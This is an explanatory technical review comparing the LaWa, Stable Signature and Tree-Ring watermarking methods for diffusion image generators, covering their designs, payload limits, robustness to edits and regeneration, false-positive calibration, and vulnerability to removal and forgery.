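Fernandez and colleagues first train two networks together, one that hides 48-bit messages in finished pictures and an extractor that reads them. They keep only the extractor. They then pick one message and fine-tune the image decoder (train it a little further) until the extractor finds that message in every picture the decoder produces. Another term in the training objective keeps the pictures close to the original decoder's. Fine-tuning uses fewer than 500 images and takes about a minute on one GPU.

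This step does not expose the decoder to cropped or compressed images. The mark resists editing only because the extractor was trained separately to read edited images.

Each decoder fine-tuned with Stable Signature can write only one message, so a service that wants a different message for each user needs a separate decoder for each. Fine-tuning a million decoders at a minute each would take one GPU nearly two years, and the service would have to store them all. With LaWa, the service only has to add a database entry for each new user.

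### Tree-Ring

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) changes the starting noise and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The service applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves, to the noise. It overwrites the centre of the result with concentric rings, whose values form a secret key, and reverses the transform. The generator turns the resulting noise into a picture as usual.

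To check an image, the service encodes it into a latent and estimates the starting noise by reversing the sampler, the procedure that removes noise step by step. This does not require the prompt. The service then applies the Fourier transform to the estimate and measures how far the centre of the result is from the key. If the distance is small enough, the image counts as marked.

Tree-Ring's key is made of rings because rotating a grid rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, and a ring looks the same after any rotation.

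### The designs side by side

| | LaWa | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 48 bits in the main tests, chosen for each image | 48 bits, fixed for each decoder | A key pattern, no bit string |
| Cost of a new user | A database entry | A GPU-minute and a stored decoder | A new key, but few keys are distinguishable |
| Change to the picture | Fine detail | Fine detail | A different picture |
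| Sampler | Any | Any | Must be reversible |
| Reading the mark | One pass through the extractor | One pass through the extractor | The sampler run backwards |
| If weights are public | Users can take the modules out | The mark is part of the weights | Users can start from unmarked noise |

Tree-Ring changes the picture far more than the other two because different starting noise leads to a different composition. *Latent Watermark* (Meng, Peng and Dong, 2024) compared marked and unmarked images made from the same prompts, using a structural similarity score on which identical images get 1. LaWa scored 0.93, Stable Signature 0.92 and Tree-Ring 0.02. The change matters little to someone who never sees the unmarked version. Tree-Ring was only slightly worse on FID, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones (lower is better). It scored 26.4, compared with 25.8 for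 Stable Signature and 24.7 for LaWa.

### When the weights are public

Stable Signature was built for models that are released to users. A company can fine-tune the decoder to add the watermark before releasing it, so there is no separate marking step for a user to delete. If everyone downloads the same copy, however, the message identifies only the model. To trace individual users, the company has to give each of them a copy with a different message.

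Fernandez and colleagues tried to remove the Stable Signature mark from their own decoder by further fine-tuning, but the images developed visible flaws before the message was gone. Later work in 2024 did remove the mark this way. The protection also depends on the original, unmarked decoder staying private, but Stable Diffusion's is public.

Users with different copies of the decoder can also combine them. In the authors' test, combining two copies gave a decoder that kept the bits on which the two messages agreed and produced random values for the rest. Two random 48-bit messages agree on about 24 bits, so the extracted string would match each user's message on about 36 bits, too few to identify either user in a large user base.

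Of the three methods, only Stable Signature gives a company any protection after it releases its model. LaWa and Tree-Ring depend on the company keeping control of image generation.

### The LaWa paper's test against Stable Signature

Rezaei and colleagues used Stable Signature's public code to fine-tune ten decoders with ten different 48-bit messages, and generated 1,000 images with each.

| | LaWa | Stable Signature |
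|---|---|---|
| PSNR (dB) | 33.5 | 32.0 |
| Average bit accuracy | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Blur, kernel size 7 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| JPEG at quality 70 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Centre crop to 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random crop to 10% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Combined edit | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Regeneration with the shared autoencoder | 0.85 | 0.55 |

LaWa's lead comes mostly from its results on rotated, blurred and compressed images. Stable Signature does better on random crops, by two points in the main paper and by six in the supplement, where it scores 0.91 and LaWa scores 0.85.

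Some of LaWa's lead probably comes from the image edits used in training rather than from where it puts the mark. Its extractor was trained on blur and rotation, and this kind of training can also help Stable Signature a lot. In a small experiment with 16-bit messages, Fernandez and colleagues found that training the extractor on JPEG compression raised its accuracy at quality 50 from 0.50 to 0.90. Training on 90-degree rotation raised accuracy for that edit from 0.56 to 0.99. The comparison between the two published systems therefore doesn't isolate the effect of where the mark is placed, and a better extractor for Stable Signature might close much of the gap.

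The result for the shared autoencoder is harder to explain this way, because neither method was trained on regeneration. Fernandez and colleagues had already found that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder erases their mark with little damage to the picture, and they suggest that it alters the frequencies that carry the message. Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, measured those frequencies and found the mark concentrated in the finest detail. LaWa's earliest module acts on the decoder's coarsest features, so part of its message may sit in larger structures that the autoencoder preserves, though nobody has tested this.

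### The case against Tree-Ring

Rezaei and colleagues did not run Tree-Ring. They argue that it cannot hide a chosen string of bits, that it works only with deterministic samplers (which add no new randomness during sampling), and that running a text-guided sampler backwards does not always recover the true starting noise.

The point about payload is right for Tree-Ring. Its inventors left open how many users' keys it could support, and *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) cites an earlier study's finding that the detector does not reliably tell different keys apart. Tree-Ring is therefore a tool for detection, while LaWa can also attribute images to users.

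But the limit comes from the ring pattern, not the starting noise. A later method, Gaussian Shading, hides a 256-bit message in the starting noise, compared with LaWa's 48 bits. Gesny and colleagues estimated that about 221 of the 256 bits were usable in unedited images, 181 after JPEG compression at quality 50, and none after a 90-degree rotation or a crop. LaWa, by contrast, handles cropping well.

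Tree-Ring is not tied to one sampler, so the objection about samplers matters less than it may seem. Gesny and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 2 and on Sana, a newer generator with a different type of sampler, and it worked on unedited images from both. However, reading the mark is slow, taking 50 backward steps on Stable Diffusion 2, though only four on Sana.

Tree-Ring works on unedited images despite imperfect inversion, because the detector needs only a rough match. *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) reports an independent reproduction on 5,000 marked and 5,000 unmarked images, with a detection rate of 99.6% at a false positive rate of 1%. Detection gets worse after editing, when the damage to the image adds to the inversion error. The same paper concludes that Tree-Ring depends heavily on recovering noise close to the original. The objection is therefore sound as a prediction about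 edited images, where an independent comparison is most useful.

### Two tests by authors of rival methods

In September 2024, Meng and colleagues compared all three methods with their own watermark. They generated images from 5,000 MS-COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and applied ten edits and removal attacks, many of them deliberately harsher than in earlier studies. The table shows the share of images that each method still detected at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, detecting a 48-bit message requires at least 33 matching bits.

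| Edit | LaWa | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness cut to a tenth | 100% | 2% | 74% |
| Contrast cut to a tenth | 93% | 0% | 65% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 85% | 28% | 24% |
| Very strong noise | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| Crop to half of each side | 92% | 99% | 76% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Strong denoising filter | 78% | 0% | 5% |
| Regeneration by Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 86% | 0.4% | 53% |
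| Two learned compressors | 81% and 81% | 70% and 34% | 31% and 33% |
| Average | 79.8% | 33.2% | 44.7% |

The average depends on the choice of edits. LaWa was trained on brightness and contrast factors down to zero, so two of the harshest-looking edits fall within its training range. The noise was far stronger than any in its training, and LaWa failed on it, as the other methods did. Still, LaWa beat each of the other two methods on nine of the ten edits, losing to Stable Signature only on crops. On captions from Flickr30k, another photograph collection, LaWa's average fell to 73.1% but was still the highest.

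Stable Signature's detection rates of zero are odd, because guessing alone should detect nearly 1% of images. Meng and colleagues tested Stable Signature with a single message. Its extractor probably returned similar strings for all badly damaged images, and those strings happened to match that message poorly.

This test also covers regeneration by a diffusion model, which the LaWa paper did not try. LaWa kept a bit accuracy of 79.5% after it, while Stable Signature's fell to 46.7%, no better than guessing. Another older method, StegaStamp, which marks finished images, did better than LaWa at 89.2% but left visible shadows in the pictures. The watermark introduced in the same paper as this test kept 99%.

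Devulapally, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Text Encoder Can Be An Object-Level Watermarking Controller*, tested 48-bit versions of LaWa and Stable Signature against three attacks that rework the image with diffusion models. On MS-COCO captions, LaWa's bit accuracy was 0.71, 0.79 and 0.79, and Stable Signature's was 0.62, 0.63 and 0.57. On captions from WikiArt, a collection of paintings, LaWa scored 0.68 to 0.78 and Stable Signature 0.52 to 0.58. The paper's own method did best, with 0.86 to 0.89 on MS-COCO.

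Both groups had a reason to make older methods look weak, but neither had an obvious reason to favour LaWa over Stable Signature. Their agreement that LaWa ranks higher, and on an accuracy of about 0.79 after most diffusion-based attacks, is therefore fairly good evidence. They disagree about cropped images, perhaps because they cropped them differently. Devulapally and colleagues found LaWa ahead there, at 0.93 against 0.82 for Stable Signature.

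### What 38 correct bits allow

At a bit accuracy of 0.79, about 38 of 48 bits are correct. If errors were independent, about 97% of images would reach the 33 correct bits that Meng and colleagues required. They measured 86%, so errors again cluster in some images.

A false positive rate of 1% is far too high for a large platform. If the service required 38 matching bits, about three in 100,000 unmarked images would pass, as would about 57% of the regenerated images. If it required 41, about 18% of the regenerated images would pass.

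The service needs 47 matching bits to identify one user among a million, nine more than the average regenerated image has. If errors were independent, about one image in 6,000 would have that many. Clustered errors should raise that share, but neither group measured attribution. After diffusion-based regeneration, LaWa can therefore still support a modest claim that an image came from the service, but it will usually fail to identify the user who made it. At the bit accuracy of 0.71 that Devulapally and colleagues measured for one attack, the average image has only 34 correct bits, and even detection becomes unreliable.

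### Rotation and cropping in Tree-Ring

Tree-Ring's rings should make it robust to rotation, and the original results supported this. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* reports an AUC of 0.935 after rotation and 0.961 after cropping. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a marked image above an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Later results are less favourable. The reproduction in *Invisible Watermarks* matched the original on unedited images but got an AUC of 0.463 after rotation. Changing the model version, the sampler or the placement of the mark did not help. A likely reason is that rotating the pixels does not simply rotate the latent.

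Gesny and colleagues describe Tree-Ring as robust to rotation but not to cropping, but in their own results it is weak against both. To catch 90% of marked images, the detector would have to flag about one in 500 billion unmarked images if the marked ones are unedited, about 16% if they are rotated by 90 degrees, and about 40% if they are cropped by 50%. The weakness under cropping is well supported, while robustness to rotation seems to depend on the set-up.

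### False alarms and forgery

Gesny and colleagues also checked whether the methods' stated false positive rates are right. Tree-Ring's detector understates the probability of a chance match because its original formula wrongly assumes that the noise recovered from an ordinary photograph looks like true random noise.

Stable Signature did better because its authors correct the extractor's output. On two sets of a million unmarked images, the corrected extractor's false positive rate matched the theory down to about one in a million, whichever message the researchers chose. Without such a correction, the worst possible message raised the rate from a nominal one in a million to about one in 100. The researchers did not test LaWa, but the LaWa paper describes no such correction, so the result strengthens the doubts about LaWa's false positive check.

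A watermark can also fail because someone puts it on an image that the service never made. *Hidden in the Noise* explains that Tree-Ring shifts generated images in a consistent way, which makes it vulnerable to removal and forgery. Tamim, Toufique and Islam (2026) reproduced an earlier forgery attack on a small scale in *Forging Tree-Ring*. The detector accepted five of six forged images and none of six unmarked ones.

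Forgery is especially serious for a method that identifies users, because an innocent person could be blamed. Rezaei and colleagues did not test whether anyone could forge a LaWa message. Fernandez and colleagues warn that an attacker who obtains Stable Signature's extractor could write another user's message into an ordinary image. LaWa also relies on a trained extractor, so a service using it would have the same reason to keep the extractor private.
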